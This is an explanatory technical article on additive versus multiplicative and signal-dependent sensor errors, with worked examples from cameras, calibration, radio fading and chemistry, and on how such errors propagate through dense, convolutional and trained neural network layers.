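# Additive and Multiplicative Sensor Errors in Neural Networks: How the Noise Model Changes Robustness Analysis

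## What is the difference between additive, multiplicative and signal-dependent errors?

A sensor converts a physical quantity, such as temperature, weight or the light falling on a pixel, into a number. When a neural network takes these numbers as inputs, any errors in them can change its output. Robustness analysis studies how large that change can be, and the result depends on the kind of error the analyst allows for. A kitchen scale that always shows 5 grams too much has an additive error. A scale that always shows 1% too much has a multiplicative error, which grows with the weight and is zero when the scale is empty. Multiplicative errors are one kind of signal-dependent error, which is any error whose size or probability depends on the true value.

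### The two basic models

Let x be the list of true readings, with one entry x_i for each channel (each sensor or pixel). In the additive model, the network receives x + δ, where the error δ does not depend on x. *Layer-Specific Lipschitz Modulation for Fault-Tolerant Multimodal Representation Learning* (Altinses and Schwung, 2026) calls this the most widely used abstraction for noise and local faults. The paper allows δ to be nonzero in only a few channels, so the additive model can also describe one broken sensor among many good ones.

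In the multiplicative model, channel i delivers x_i(1 + ε_i), where ε_i is the relative error. An ε_i of 0.1 makes the reading 10% too high, and an ε_i of −1 makes it zero. Typical causes are gain drift in a sensor and fading in a radio channel.

A multiplicative error changes the reading x_i to x_i(1 + ε_i) = x_i + x_iε_i, so it is equivalent to an additive error δ_i = x_iε_i. For all channels at once, δ = diag(x)ε, where diag(x) is the diagonal matrix of the readings. For example, if three channels have true readings x = (10, 1, 0.1) and each has an error of 10%, the equivalent additive error is δ = (1, 0.1, 0.01) and the network receives (11, 1.1, 0.11). The largest absolute error is 100 times the smallest, although the relative error is the same in every channel. An offset of 0.1 in every channel would instead be 1% of the first reading, 10% of the second and 100% of the third.

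### Errors that grow with the signal

Some errors fall between these two cases because they grow with the signal, but less than proportionally. All of these errors can be written in one form, in which the sensor outputs x + s(x)η, where η is a random number with mean zero and variance one, and s(x) is the standard deviation of the error when the true value is x. *Modeling and Estimation of Signal-Dependent and Correlated Noise* (Azzari, Borges and Foi, 2018) uses this form for cameras and allows s to be any nonnegative function. Three choices of s are common, each proportional to a different power of x. The table applies them to the three channels above, scaled so that they agree at x = 1.

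| Standard deviation s(x) | At x = 10 | At x = 1 | At x = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (power 0, additive) | 0.1, or 1% | 0.1, or 10% | 0.1, or 100% |
| 0.1√x (power 1/2, photon counting) | 0.32, or 3.2% | 0.1, or 10% | 0.032, or 32% |
| 0.1x (power 1, multiplicative) | 1, or 10% | 0.1, or 10% | 0.01, or 10% |

The number of photons that hit a pixel follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, so the standard deviation is the square root of the mean. Brighter pixels therefore have larger absolute errors but smaller relative errors.

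Azzari and colleagues checked the pattern by photographing one still scene 30 times with a Samsung phone sensor. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, pixels with a mean of 0.3 had a variance of 0.0014, and pixels with a mean of 0.7 had a variance of 0.0029. Variance rose by a factor of 2.1 while brightness rose by a factor of 2.3, which is close to the proportional increase expected from photon counting. The line variance = 0.0043 × brightness + 0.00006 fits both values well. Its small constant is the additive part of the noise, which remains in the dark.

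At a brightness of 0.95, the line predicts a variance of about 0.0042, but the measured variance was only 0.0024 because the sensor recorded any value above 1, the top of its scale, as exactly 1. This clipping is signal-dependent, since it happens only near the ends of the range, but it can't be described by a power of the signal. It also shifts the average reading away from the true value, unlike zero-mean noise.

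### Does the multiplicative model contain the additive one?

Altinses and Schwung write that the multiplicative model "generalizes the additive one", because any additive error δ_i can be written as a relative error ε_i = δ_i/x_i, provided x_i is nonzero. This is correct for each individual reading. If the true value is x = 10, an offset of 0.1 and a gain error of 1% both give a reading of 10.1, so one reading isn't enough to tell them apart.

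The condition matters because real inputs contain many zeros. If x_i = 0, then x_i(1 + ε_i) = 0 for every ε_i, so a gain error has no effect, while an offset still changes the input. Beerens and Higham (2023) use this property in *Adversarial Ink*. They perturbed images of handwritten digits by changing each pixel in proportion to its own value, so the background pixels, stored as zeros, stayed the same and only the ink changed. A method that limited only the overall size of the perturbation left visible smears across the background of the same image.

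A second difficulty arises close to zero. To imitate a constant offset of 0.1, the relative error has to be 0.01 at x = 10, 1 at x = 0.1 and 100 at x = 0.001. It therefore depends on the signal, and it exceeds any fixed limit on ε as x approaches zero. So if one set of errors keeps every channel within 10% of its true value and another keeps every channel within 0.1 of its true value, neither set contains the other. The word "generalizes" is therefore accurate only for single readings, not for the sets and distributions used in robustness analysis.

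The same caution applies to the reverse translation. *Analyse non standard du bruit*, a French mathematical note from 2006, considers a sensor with both kinds of noise, y = n₁x + n₂, where n₁ has mean 1. It rewrites the reading as x + n, with n = n₂ + (n₁ − 1)x, and concludes that one can always return to the purely additive case. The new error n has the same mean as n₂, which is the property that matters for the note's purpose of estimating a signal from noisy data. But n still contains x, so the error depends on the signal even though it is written as an additive term, and a theorem that requires the error to be independent of the signal does not apply.

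The ordinary calibration line, reading = gain × signal + offset, has both a multiplicative and an additive term. The European Machine Vision Association's standard for testing cameras, EMVA (2021), describes the mean grey value of a linear camera this way, as a dark value plus the overall system gain K times the number of electrons that light has released in the pixel. An error in K is a gain error, and an unexpected change in the dark value is an offset error.

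### Random or fixed, shared or separate

Additive and multiplicative errors can each be random or fixed. JCGM, the joint committee that publishes the international vocabulary of metrology, defines random error as the part that varies unpredictably when one repeats a measurement, and systematic error as the part that stays the same or changes predictably. Averaging 100 independent readings reduces the random error to a tenth of that in a single reading but leaves the fixed error unchanged. The formula x_i(1 + ε_i) describes both a gain that varies unpredictably around 1, which is a random multiplicative error, and an amplifier gain stuck at 1.1, which is a fixed one.

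Some errors vary randomly from pixel to pixel but stay fixed over time. The pixels of a camera differ slightly in manufacture, so each has its own gain. Azzari and colleagues model the gains across the array with a Gaussian distribution, but each pixel repeats its own error in every frame. EMVA therefore treats noise over time separately from nonuniformity across the sensor. Azzari and colleagues combine all the sources into a standard deviation of √(cy² + ay + b) at brightness y. This contains all three powers from the table: b is the additive part, ay comes from photon counting, and cy² comes from the unequal gains, which dominate when the image is bright enough.

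A gain error can also be common to all channels or separate for each. Older CCD camera chips pass a whole row of pixels through one amplifier, so a wrong gain scales the row together, whereas in the CMOS chips in today's phones each pixel has its own amplifier. In the running example, a common gain of 1.1 gives (11, 1.1, 0.11), and the first reading is still ten times the second. Separate errors of +10%, −10% and +10% give (11, 0.9, 0.11), and the ratio of the first two readings rises from 10 to about 12.2. Separate gains therefore change the proportions of the input, which many tasks rely on, while a common gain changes only its overall size.

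None of this depends on whether the error comes from noise, a fault or an attack. Noise is the fluctuation of a sensor that is working properly. A fault is a departure from the sensor's specification, such as a drifted amplifier or a dead channel. An attack is a perturbation that someone has constructed to change the network's output. The attack of Beerens and Higham obeys the limit |δ_i| ≤ ε|x_i|. They compute it by writing δ = Dv with D = diag(|x|), which is the substitution from above with the signs moved into v, and then search for values of v that change the digit the network outputs. With noise these values are random, and with a fault they depend on the hardware. A guarantee against every perturbation within the limit therefore also covers noise and faults within it, but an average over random noise gives no guarantee against an attack of the same size.

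### How preprocessing changes the kind of error

Networks seldom receive raw sensor readings, and preprocessing can turn one kind of error into another. Dividing by a constant doesn't change the kind of error. When Azzari and colleagues divide 10-bit pixel values by 1023 to scale them to between 0 and 1, a 10% error remains a 10% error.

Taking the logarithm of the readings turns a gain error into an offset, because log(x(1 + ε)) = log x + log(1 + ε). In the running example, a 10% gain error adds 0.095 to the natural logarithm of every channel, whatever its reading. But an offset in the original readings becomes signal-dependent. Adding 0.1 to each channel before taking the logarithm shifts the results by 0.01, 0.095 and 0.69, with the largest shift in the weakest channel. The method also works only for readings above zero.

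The square root similarly makes the standard deviation of photon noise roughly constant. The function 2√x has slope 1/√x at x, so it turns an error with standard deviation √x into one with a standard deviation of about 1 at any brightness. Azzari and colleagues describe a refined version, the generalized Anscombe transformation, for cameras that also have additive noise. It makes the variance only approximately constant, and it fails to do so if the noise parameters are wrong.

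Standardisation is the most common preprocessing step for sensor data, and its effect is easy to overlook. The engineer subtracts the mean μ of the training data and divides by their standard deviation σ, so that the network receives z = (x − μ)/σ. If the sensor now delivers (1 + ε)x, the network receives

z' = (1 + ε)z + εμ/σ.

Standardizing the input turns a pure gain error into a gain error plus an offset. Suppose temperatures have a mean of 300 K and a standard deviation of 5 K, and the sensor has a gain error of 1%. The standardized reading is then z' = 1.01z + 0.6, where z is the correct value. At a true temperature of 310 K, the network should receive z = 2 but receives 2.62. The offset accounts for 0.6 standard deviations of this error and the gain term for only 0.02, so the multiplicative fault reaches the network almost entirely as an offset.

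The size of that offset depends on where the sensor's scale has its zero. If the same thermometer worked in degrees Celsius and its gain error acted on that scale, the mean would be about 27 and the offset about 0.05, less than a tenth as large. A channel whose training mean is zero would have no offset. Two channels with the same percentage error can therefore have quite different errors at the network's input, so an analyst has to look at the values after preprocessing to know which error model applies.

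Subtracting a dark value has the same effect on a camera. In the EMVA formula, the gain K also multiplies the dark signal. If K rises by 10% while the software keeps subtracting the old dark value, the result is 1.1 times the true light signal plus a tenth of the old dark value. A fault in the gain alone therefore produces both a gain error and an offset error.

### The tools of a standard robustness analysis

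Four concepts recur in work on how networks respond to such errors.

The Jacobian J of a network f is the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. The entry in row j and column i is the rate at which output j changes with input i. For a small input error δ, f(x + δ) is approximately f(x) + Jδ, where J is evaluated at x. The Jacobian generally varies with the input, so this approximation holds only near x.

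The Lipschitz constant L of a network is the largest factor by which the network can magnify the distance between two inputs. It gives the bound ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖, where the double bars denote length, usually Euclidean. The bound holds for every input and for errors of any size, but it is often loose because it applies the magnification of the worst pair of inputs to every pair.

The usual set of allowed perturbations is a norm ball, which contains all inputs within a fixed distance r of x. In the running example, the error δ = (1, 0.1, 0.01) has length 1.005, so a ball must have at least that radius to include it. Such a ball also includes an error of 1 in the third channel alone, which would make a true 0.1 read as 1.1. Expressing the radius as a percentage of the input's length still allows this error. *Robust low-rank training via approximate orthonormal constraints* (2023) measures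 a network's sensitivity by its condition number, the worst case over perturbations of a given relative size, where "relative" means relative to the length of the whole input. Beerens and Higham's limit is instead relative to each component, which gives a set with a very different shape.

A certificate is a proof that the network's decision stays the same for every perturbation in a stated set. The simplest kind uses the margin m by which the winning class leads the runner-up and the Lipschitz constant L of the class scores. An error of length r can lower the winning score by at most Lr and raise a rival's by at most Lr, so the decision stays the same as long as r is less than m/(2L). With a margin of 3 and a Lipschitz constant of 2, the certificate covers every error shorter than 0.75. It does not cover the 10% gain error of the running example, which has a length of 1.005.

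## Which real sensor faults depend on the signal?

In a typical sensor, the physical quantity produces a small, roughly proportional electrical signal, which electronics amplify and convert into a number. A change in the proportionality or amplification causes a gain error, while a stray voltage or electronic noise causes an additive one. For a true value x, the table gives the reading y and the error under each of the common faults.

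| Fault | Reading y | Error y − x |
|---|---|---|
| Offset error | x + b | b |
| Drifting offset | x + b(t) | b(t) |
| Gain error | gx | (g − 1)x |
| Fluctuating gain | g(t)x | (g(t) − 1)x |
| Lost signal | 0 | −x |
| Stuck reading | c | c − x |
| Saturation at M | the smaller of x and M | 0 up to M, then M − x |
| Fading radio link | hx + n | (h − 1)x + n |

Only the two offset faults have errors that do not depend on x. The error of a stuck reading changes one for one with the signal, although its constant output may make the fault look additive. A stuck reading is equivalent to a gain of zero plus an offset of c.

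### Gain, offset and drift

A calibration error usually combines a wrong gain g with an offset b, so the sensor reads y = gx + b when the true value is x. With a gain of 1.02 and an offset of 0.5, a true value of 10 reads 10.7 and a true value of 100 reads 102.5. The offset causes most of the error at 10, but the gain causes most of it at 100. At −25 the two errors cancel, so checking the sensor only at that value would miss the fault.

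*Modeling, Detection, and Disambiguation of Sensor Faults for Aerospace Applications* (Balaban, Saxena and colleagues) lists the physical causes of such errors for eight types of sensor. A thermocouple measures the temperature difference between two junctions, so a change at the reference junction causes an offset. A piezoelectric accelerometer produces a voltage when a small mass presses on a crystal. If the bond between the mass and the crystal weakens, less of the force reaches the crystal and all readings shrink by the same factor.

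One sensor can have both kinds of fault. A Hall-effect sensor produces a voltage proportional to the magnetic field times the current through the sensor. If the current falls by 5%, so does every reading. Residual magnetism in the sensor's core adds an offset to the readings.

Offset and gain errors can both change over time. Balaban and colleagues use "drift" only for a changing offset, and represent a changing gain with a scale factor that varies with time. The offset of a resistance thermometer, for example, can drift by several degrees a year at high temperatures.

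A sensor whose gain fluctuates randomly around 1 gives the reading y = (1 + ε(t))x, where x is the true value. If ε has mean zero and standard deviation σ, the reading has standard deviation σ|x|. One example is a position sensor in which a magnetic core moves inside a transformer, so the output is proportional to both the displacement and the supply voltage. If the voltage varies by 2%, the reading varies by 0.2 mm at a displacement of 10 mm, by 0.02 mm at 1 mm and not at all at the center. Two such sensors on the same supply share the same gain, so the ratio of their readings stays correct.

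### How Balaban and colleagues modelled faults

Balaban and colleagues model each fault with an added noise term. A bias is x + b + noise, and a drift is x + b(t) + noise. A scaling fault is a(t)x + noise, so even this multiplicative fault has an additive part. A hard fault is a constant plus noise, and a loss of signal is the special case in which the constant is zero.

They also collected typical fault sizes from earlier publications. The scale factors were between 0.3 and 0.7 or between 2.5 and 4.8, which are relative errors of −70% to −30% and 150% to 380%. An analysis that assumes small relative errors can cover slow changes in gain but not failures of this size.

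The reported biases ranged from 1.2% to 60% of the nominal value, but a bias given as a percentage can still be additive. In their own experiments, Balaban and colleagues set the bias as a percentage of an average temperature of 80 °F, so a 1% bias adds 0.8 °F at every temperature.

The data came from an electromechanical actuator, a motor-driven screw that moves a load, on a test stand at the manufacturer Moog. The team damaged the actuator itself by blocking a channel for its ball bearings and cutting flaws into the screw, but added the sensor faults to the recordings afterwards in software. They added the bias and drift to a temperature signal, and the scaling fault and loss of signal to accelerometer signals. To simulate the loss, they replaced all later data with zeros.

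The team then trained a small neural network to distinguish the faults. When the scale factor was close to one, the share of faults that the network detected but could not identify rose to 29%.

Balaban and colleagues simulated the sensor faults because few recordings of real ones exist and specific faults are hard to produce on purpose. Their results therefore show how well a classifier recognizes faults generated from formulas, but don't test whether real faults follow those formulas. There is broader evidence that these types of fault occur. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) cites field studies that report offset and gain errors, drift, stuck readings and missing values.

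### Lost and saturated readings

When a sensor channel drops to zero, its relative error is −1, so the size of the error depends on the signal. Suppose the channel records each reading as zero instead of its true value x with probability p, regardless of x. The recorded value then has mean (1 − p)x and standard deviation √(p(1 − p))|x|. If p is 0.1, the readings are 10% too low on average and have a standard deviation of 30% of the true value.

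The effect on a network also depends on whether the zero enters before or after standardization. For the thermometer with a training mean of 300 K and a standard deviation of 5 K, a raw reading of zero becomes −60 after standardization, far outside the training data. If the software inserts the zero after standardization, the network receives the training mean. Some systems instead repeat the last valid reading, which gives an error equal to the change in the signal since that reading.

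Lost readings can also bias the mean when the chance of losing a reading depends on its value. Suppose the true values are the whole numbers from 1 to 10, all equally common, and the system discards every reading above 8. The remaining readings have a mean of 4.5, although the true mean is 5.5. Discarding a fifth of the readings at random would leave the expected mean at 5.5. Collecting more data doesn't correct the bias, but the gaps are informative because every missing reading must have been a 9 or a 10.

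A saturated sensor reads the top of its scale, however far the true value exceeds it. If the limit is 10, true values of 12 and 20 both read 10, with relative errors of about −17% and −50%. No later correction can recover the difference between the two values. Noise pushes some readings to the limit before the average reaches it, so EMVA sets a camera's saturation level at the brightness where 0.1% to 0.2% of the pixels show the highest possible value.

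The same problem occurs at the dark end of the scale, where a camera can't record a negative number. If the noise fluctuated around zero, clipping would remove its negative half and raise the average. EMVA tells testers to set the camera's offset just high enough that no more than about 0.5% of the pixels read zero. The offset prevents a signal-dependent error, and software can subtract it later.

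### Fading radio links

When a sensor sends its reading s by radio as an analog signal, the receiver obtains

y = hs + n,

where h is the gain of the radio channel and n is noise in the receiver. The gain varies randomly as objects move and reflections change, so fading combines a multiplicative error with an additive one.

If h is known, the receiver can divide y by h, which gives y/h = s + n/h. This removes the gain error but multiplies the noise by 1/|h|. If s is 10, h is 0.2 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the signal arrives as 2. Dividing by h restores the signal to 10 and raises the noise to 0.5. In a deeper fade, with h at 0.01, the noise would be 10, as large as the signal.

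In practice the receiver has only an estimate ĥ of the true gain h, so dividing by it gives (h/ĥ)s + n/ĥ. If h is 0.2 and ĥ is 0.22, a signal of 10 becomes 9.1, a gain error of −9%, and the division also magnifies the noise.

For some channels, the magnified noise has infinite variance. In Rayleigh fading, a standard model for links without a direct line of sight, |h|² follows an exponential distribution. The variance of the noise after division is proportional to the average of 1/|h|², which is infinite because values of |h|² near zero are too common. As a result, a few very deep fades dominate the squared error.

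Receivers can avoid this by correcting only part of the gain. Suppose that s has mean zero and variance 1, h is 0.1 and the noise again has a standard deviation of 0.1. Dividing by h multiplies y by 10 and gives s + 10n, with a mean squared error of 1. The multiplier that minimizes the mean squared error is h/(h² + 0.01), which is 5. It gives 0.5s + 5n, which has a gain error of −50% but a mean squared error of only 0.5.

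Digital links usually discard damaged messages, so a deep fade causes a lost reading instead of a scaled one. A radio channel can therefore produce gain errors in one system and dropouts in another.

### A worked example for a camera pixel

The usual model of a camera pixel, the Poisson-Gaussian model, combines photon noise with Gaussian noise from the electronics, known as read noise. EMVA adds the fixed differences in gain between pixels, as Azzari and colleagues do. Let N be the average number of electrons that light releases in a pixel, r the read noise in electrons and c the relative spread of the gains. The total standard deviation across pixels is then

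√(r² + N + c²N²).

This example leaves out the digital converter's rounding error and the differences in dark signal between pixels, which EMVA's full formula includes. The table uses a read noise of 5 electrons and a gain variation of 1%. All noise values are in electrons.

| Signal N | Read noise | Photon noise | Gain variation | Total | Total as share of signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 3.2 | 0.1 | 5.9 | 59% |
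| 100 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 11.2 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 31.6 | 10 | 33.5 | 3.4% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 100 | 100 | 141.5 | 1.4% |

Independent errors add by their variances, so the total is smaller than the sum of the parts. At 10,000 electrons, for example, read noise contributes 25 to the variance, and photon noise and gain variation contribute 10,000 each. Read noise is the largest part below 25 electrons, photon noise between 25 and 10,000, and gain variation above that. The additive model therefore suits the darkest parts of an image, and the multiplicative model suits only the brightest.

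The upper boundary depends strongly on sensor quality. EMVA gives 0.3% to 1.0% as the typical spatial variation, and the example uses the top of that range. At 0.3%, gain variation would not exceed photon noise until the signal reached about 111,000 electrons, more than many pixels can hold.

Read noise and photon noise are random and change with every frame, while the gain differences form a fixed pattern. Averaging 100 frames at a signal of 100 electrons reduces the total error from 11.2 to 1.5 electrons. At 10,000 electrons, it reduces the error only from 141.5 to 100.5, because the fixed pattern remains. To remove the pattern, an engineer can photograph an evenly lit surface, estimate each pixel's gain and divide later images by these gains. A network trained on images from one camera may adapt to that camera's pattern, but a replacement camera will have a different one.

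Cameras also have an additive fixed pattern, because the dark signal differs from pixel to pixel. Heat releases electrons even without light, and their number grows with temperature and exposure time. Subtracting a dark image removes the pattern only if both images have the same exposure time, so EMVA requires testers who vary the exposure time to take dark images at each setting.

### Additive and multiplicative noise in chemical measurements

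Chemical instruments have a similar mixture of errors. *A Two-Component Model for Measurement Error in Analytical Chemistry* (Rocke and Lorenzato, 1995) combines two common assumptions about the standard deviation of a measured concentration: that it grows in proportion to the concentration, which fails near zero, and that it stays constant, which fails at high concentrations. The paper applies the combined model to measurements of toluene by gas chromatography.

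In its usual form, the model is y = a + bxe^η + n, where x is the concentration, a and b are the calibration constants, and η and n are independent Gaussian errors with mean zero. The exponential keeps the random gain positive. When η is small, e^η is close to 1 + η, so the random gain is about the same as in the multiplicative model.

An instrument with a = 0, b = 1, an additive error of 0.1 and a relative error of 10% has a total error of about 0.1 at a concentration of 0.1, 0.14 at 1 and 1.0 at 10. The additive and relative parts are equal at a concentration of 1, the ratio of the additive error to the relative error. An accuracy rule for this instrument needs an absolute limit below that point and a percentage limit above it, such as 0.3 for concentrations up to 1 and 30% for higher ones. A limit of 30% throughout would allow an error of only 0.003 at a concentration of 0.01, far less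 than the additive error of 0.1.

The additive part also determines the limit of detection, the smallest concentration an instrument can reliably distinguish from zero. *Detection Limits and Goodness-of-Fit Measures for the Two-Component Model* (Wilson et al., 2004) uses the model to set such limits. A purely multiplicative model would give a limit of zero, because an empty sample would always read exactly zero and any nonzero reading would mean the substance was present.

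### Identifying the kind of error from data

An engineer can identify the kind of random error by plotting variance against mean level. The sensor measures a constant input many times, and the engineer calculates the mean and the variance of the readings. The procedure is then repeated at other levels across the sensor's range. If the mean μ excludes the reading at zero input, the points should follow

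variance = A + Bμ + Cμ².

Additive noise gives a horizontal line at A, photon noise a straight line with slope B, and multiplicative noise a parabola. When one kind of noise dominates, the points on logarithmic axes have a slope of 0, 1 or 2 respectively. Most real sensors need at least two of the terms. Wilson and colleagues give two statistics for checking how well the model with only A and C fits the data.

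The signal levels have to cover a wide range to distinguish photon noise from multiplicative noise. If the mean rises by 20%, photon noise raises the variance by 20% and multiplicative noise raises it by 44%. With 30 Gaussian readings at each level, each variance estimate has a relative uncertainty of √(2/29), or 26%, which is too large to tell the two apart. If the mean rises tenfold, the variance would grow by a factor of 10 or 100, which is an obvious difference.

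Cameras make the test easier because each image contains many pixels. With a million pixels, the uncertainty of the variance is about 0.14%. EMVA requires at least 50 exposure levels for a full test, with two images at each. The fit uses only levels up to 70% of saturation because clipping lowers the variance near the top of the scale.

The slope of this line is also the camera's gain. If the gain is K grey levels per electron, N electrons give a mean of KN and a photon variance of K²N, so the photon variance divided by the mean is K. With a gain of 0.5, the pixel in the example would have means of 50 and 5,000 grey levels at 100 and 10,000 electrons, and variances over time of about 31 and 2,506. The line between these points has a slope of 0.5.

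Two images are needed because the variance within a single image also includes the fixed pattern. In the example, that variance would be about 5,006 at the higher level, and the estimated gain would be 1.0, twice the true value. Subtracting one image from the other cancels the fixed pattern and leaves twice the variance of the random noise. The difference between 5,006 and 2,506 is the variance of the pattern. Its square root is 50 grey levels, or 1% of the mean, which recovers the gain variation.

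This method can hide random changes in the gain of the whole camera. If that gain differs slightly between the two images, all pixels become brighter or darker together, and EMVA's formula subtracts the resulting difference between the image means. EMVA therefore also asks testers to plot this difference against brightness. A fluctuating gain makes the differences grow with brightness, but so does a flickering lamp, and the tester needs to measure the light separately to tell them apart.

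Many cameras process their images before anyone can measure the noise, so the three-term formula may no longer fit. *Empirical Characterization of Camera Noise* describes a method that needs no formula. For each exposure setting, it groups pixels with similar mean brightness and estimates the variance of each group. The results can form a table of the noise for any brightness, shutter time and gain setting.

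Repeated readings at a constant input can't reveal a fixed offset or gain error, because every reading contains the same error. Finding these errors requires inputs with known values. If a sensor with a straight-line response reads 0.5 at a true value of 0 and 103.5 at a true value of 100, its offset is 0.5 and its gain is 1.03. A third known input tests whether the response is a straight line. Repeating the measurements weeks later shows whether the offset or gain has drifted.

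## How does an input error pass through a network under each model?

Each layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, sums the products and adds a constant called a bias. Most layers then apply a nonlinear function to each result, most commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. For a single layer with random weights, the expected effect of an input error has an exact formula, which already shows how the two error models differ.

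### A dense layer with random weights

In a dense layer, every output depends on every input. For an input x, a layer with weight matrix W and biases b computes Wx + b before applying its nonlinear function. An input error δ changes this to W(x + δ) + b. The biases cancel in the difference, so the error at this stage is Wδ.

Altinses and Schwung calculate the expected size of this error when the weights are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance σ_W². This describes a network before training and is only an approximation afterwards. The error in output j is

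e_j = Σ_i W_ji δ_i.

Squaring this sum produces a term W_ji²δ_i² for each input, along with cross terms that contain the product of two different weights. The cross terms average to zero because the weights are independent with mean zero, and each W_ji² averages to σ_W². One output therefore has an expected squared error of σ_W²Σδ_i². Adding up all M outputs gives the total error energy, which is the squared length of the output error:

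E‖Wδ‖² = Mσ_W² Σ_i δ_i².

For a multiplicative error, δ_i = x_iε_i, so the energy is

E‖W diag(x)ε‖² = Mσ_W² Σ_i x_i²ε_i².

In the running example, the readings are (10, 1, 0.1), and a 10% gain error in each gives δ = (1, 0.1, 0.01). The squared errors sum to 1.0101, and the channel with the largest reading contributes 99% of that. With an offset of 0.1 in every channel, the squared errors sum to 0.03, and each channel contributes a third.

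Without biases, the clean output has an expected energy of Mσ_W²Σx_i². Dividing the error energy by this cancels the number of outputs and the weight variance. A 10% gain error in every channel gives a ratio of 1%, or a 10% error in the output's length. The offsets cause a 1.7% error in length. If all three readings are ten times smaller, the gain errors still cause a 10% error, but the same offsets cause a 17% error.

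Because the formula contains only squares, it gives the same energy for gain errors of (+10%, +10%, +10%) and (+10%, −10%, +10%). But for any particular set of weights, the first error, a common gain, makes Wx exactly 10% longer without changing its direction, while the second usually changes both its length and direction.

### A convolutional layer

In a convolutional layer, each output depends only on a small window of the input, and the layer applies the same small set of weights, the kernel, at every position. Let n_i be the number of outputs that input i reaches. With a 3 × 3 kernel that moves one pixel at a time, a pixel away from the border reaches nine outputs in each output image. If the kernel weights have variance σ_k², the expected energies are

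E‖Cδ‖² = σ_k² Σ_i n_iδ_i² for an additive error, and

E‖C diag(x)ε‖² = σ_k² Σ_i n_ix_i²ε_i² for a multiplicative one.

Altinses and Schwung also give an upper bound for the additive case, σ_k²rKΣδ_i², where r is the number of faulty inputs and K is the largest n_i. The factor r is unnecessary, because replacing every n_i with K already gives σ_k²KΣδ_i².

Their derivation assumes that all nonzero entries of C are independent, although a real convolution reuses its kernel. The formulas still hold because the cross terms involve only weights within one window, where the kernel uses each weight once. Cross terms appear when the weights within a window are correlated, as they can be after training. Overlapping windows alone don't add them, although Altinses and Schwung warn that they do.

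### Does convolution concentrate the error?

Altinses and Schwung argue that convolution leaves more error energy in each affected output than a dense layer does, which makes a fault easier to detect. Their Theorem 3.5 divides the convolutional energy by s = Σn_i and the dense energy by M. It states that

E‖Cδ‖²/s ≥ E‖Wδ‖²/M

when the two weight variances are equal and the squared errors are "distributed appropriately". If both variances equal σ², the left side is σ²Σn_iδ_i²/Σn_i and the right side is σ²Σδ_i². The left side is a weighted mean of the squared errors, while the right side is their sum. A mean of positive numbers can't exceed their sum, so the inequality reverses whenever two or more inputs are faulty, however the errors are distributed. With one faulty input the two sides are equal.

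The printed proof relies on s being much smaller than M. But the convolutional energy is also smaller, because each faulty input reaches fewer outputs. Suppose the three channels of the running example each reach three outputs of a convolutional layer, the dense layer has 100 outputs, and all weights have variance 1. The convolutional energy is 3.03, or 0.34 when divided by s = 9. The dense energy is 101, or 1.01 per output, three times the convolutional value.

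The sum s counts an output more than once if several faulty inputs reach it, but the theorem still fails when each output is counted once. If the three faulty channels are neighbors in a row and the kernel is three inputs wide, they affect five outputs, with an average energy of 0.61. A convolutional output receives errors only from inputs in its own window, whereas a dense output receives errors from every faulty input. With equal variances, the convolutional and dense averages match only if every affected window contains every faulty input, as when a fault hits all three color channels of a single pixel.

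The practical argument can still be correct, because the two kinds of layer rarely have equal weight variances. Engineers usually set the initial variance according to the fan-in n, the number of inputs to each output. He initialization, a common rule for ReLU networks, uses a variance of 2/n. The expected squared error of an output is then twice the mean squared error of its inputs. A convolutional layer takes this mean over a small window, but a dense layer takes it over the whole input, where the many correct readings reduce the effect of a local fault.

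A grayscale image of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 inputs. The weight variance is 2/784 in a dense layer and 2/9 in a 3 × 3 convolution, about 87 times as large. If ten pixels have errors of size d and no convolution window contains two of them, each affected convolutional output has an expected squared error of 0.22d², compared with 0.026d² for each dense output. If every pixel has an error of size d, the expected squared error is 2d² per output in both layers, so convolution has no advantage.

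Altinses and Schwung also examined how errors spread in the trained encoders of their fault-correcting system. They corrupted blocks of the input and compared the encoded values with the clean ones for 150 test samples. Most encoded values stayed the same in the convolutional camera encoder, while nearly all of them changed in the sensor encoder. This supports the claim that convolution keeps errors local, but they did not compare energy per output at equal weight variance, and the two encoders processed different kinds of data. They also call the sensor encoder dense when discussing this experiment, but describe it as a one-dimensional convolutional network in the set-up.

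He initialization also keeps relative errors roughly constant in wide, deep networks before training. Each layer's weights double the mean squared error, and ReLU then halves it because about half of the units output zero. The signal's mean square changes in the same way, so a small input error of 10% remains about 10% from layer to layer. Noise inside the layers, which *Internal noise in deep neural networks* (2026) simulates, instead adds a new error at every layer.

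### Trained networks: the derivative times the signal

Training makes the weights depend on one another, so the cross terms no longer average to zero. For small errors, the Jacobian J replaces the random weight matrix, and the output error is approximately Jδ for an additive error δ and J diag(x)ε for a multiplicative error ε. J diag(x) is the scaled Jacobian, in which each derivative is multiplied by its channel's reading. For positive readings, its entries are also the derivatives with respect to ln x.

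The scaling can reverse the channels' order of importance. Suppose the output of interest is the winning class's lead over the runner-up, which is 0.7 at the readings in the running example. The table gives the lead's derivative with respect to each channel and the change each error would cause in the lead.

| Channel | Reading | Derivative | Derivative × reading | Offset of 0.1 | Gain error of 10% |
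|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.05 |

The third channel is the most sensitive to an offset and the least sensitive to a gain error. Offsets of 0.1 in all three channels lower the lead by 0.58, from 0.7 to 0.12.

The effect of gain errors depends on whether the channels share the same error. A common gain of 1.1 raises the lead by only 0.05, because the contributions partly cancel. Separate errors of −10%, +10% and +10% each lower the lead, by 0.35 in total. If the gain errors are independent with a standard deviation of 10%, the lead has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √(2² + 1² + 0.5²), or 0.23.

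Researchers who study how to explain network decisions call the scaled Jacobian gradient × input and use it to estimate how much each input contributed to a score. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (Armenta, 2026) studies a matrix that consists of the scaled Jacobian and one extra column for the biases. A ReLU network equals a linear function plus a constant, Jx + c, as long as no unit switches between zero and positive output. Each row of the matrix therefore adds up exactly to the score of one class. Computing the matrix takes one backward pass per class, the same operation that training uses to find derivatives. An input's column is zero when its reading is zero, however large the derivative is.

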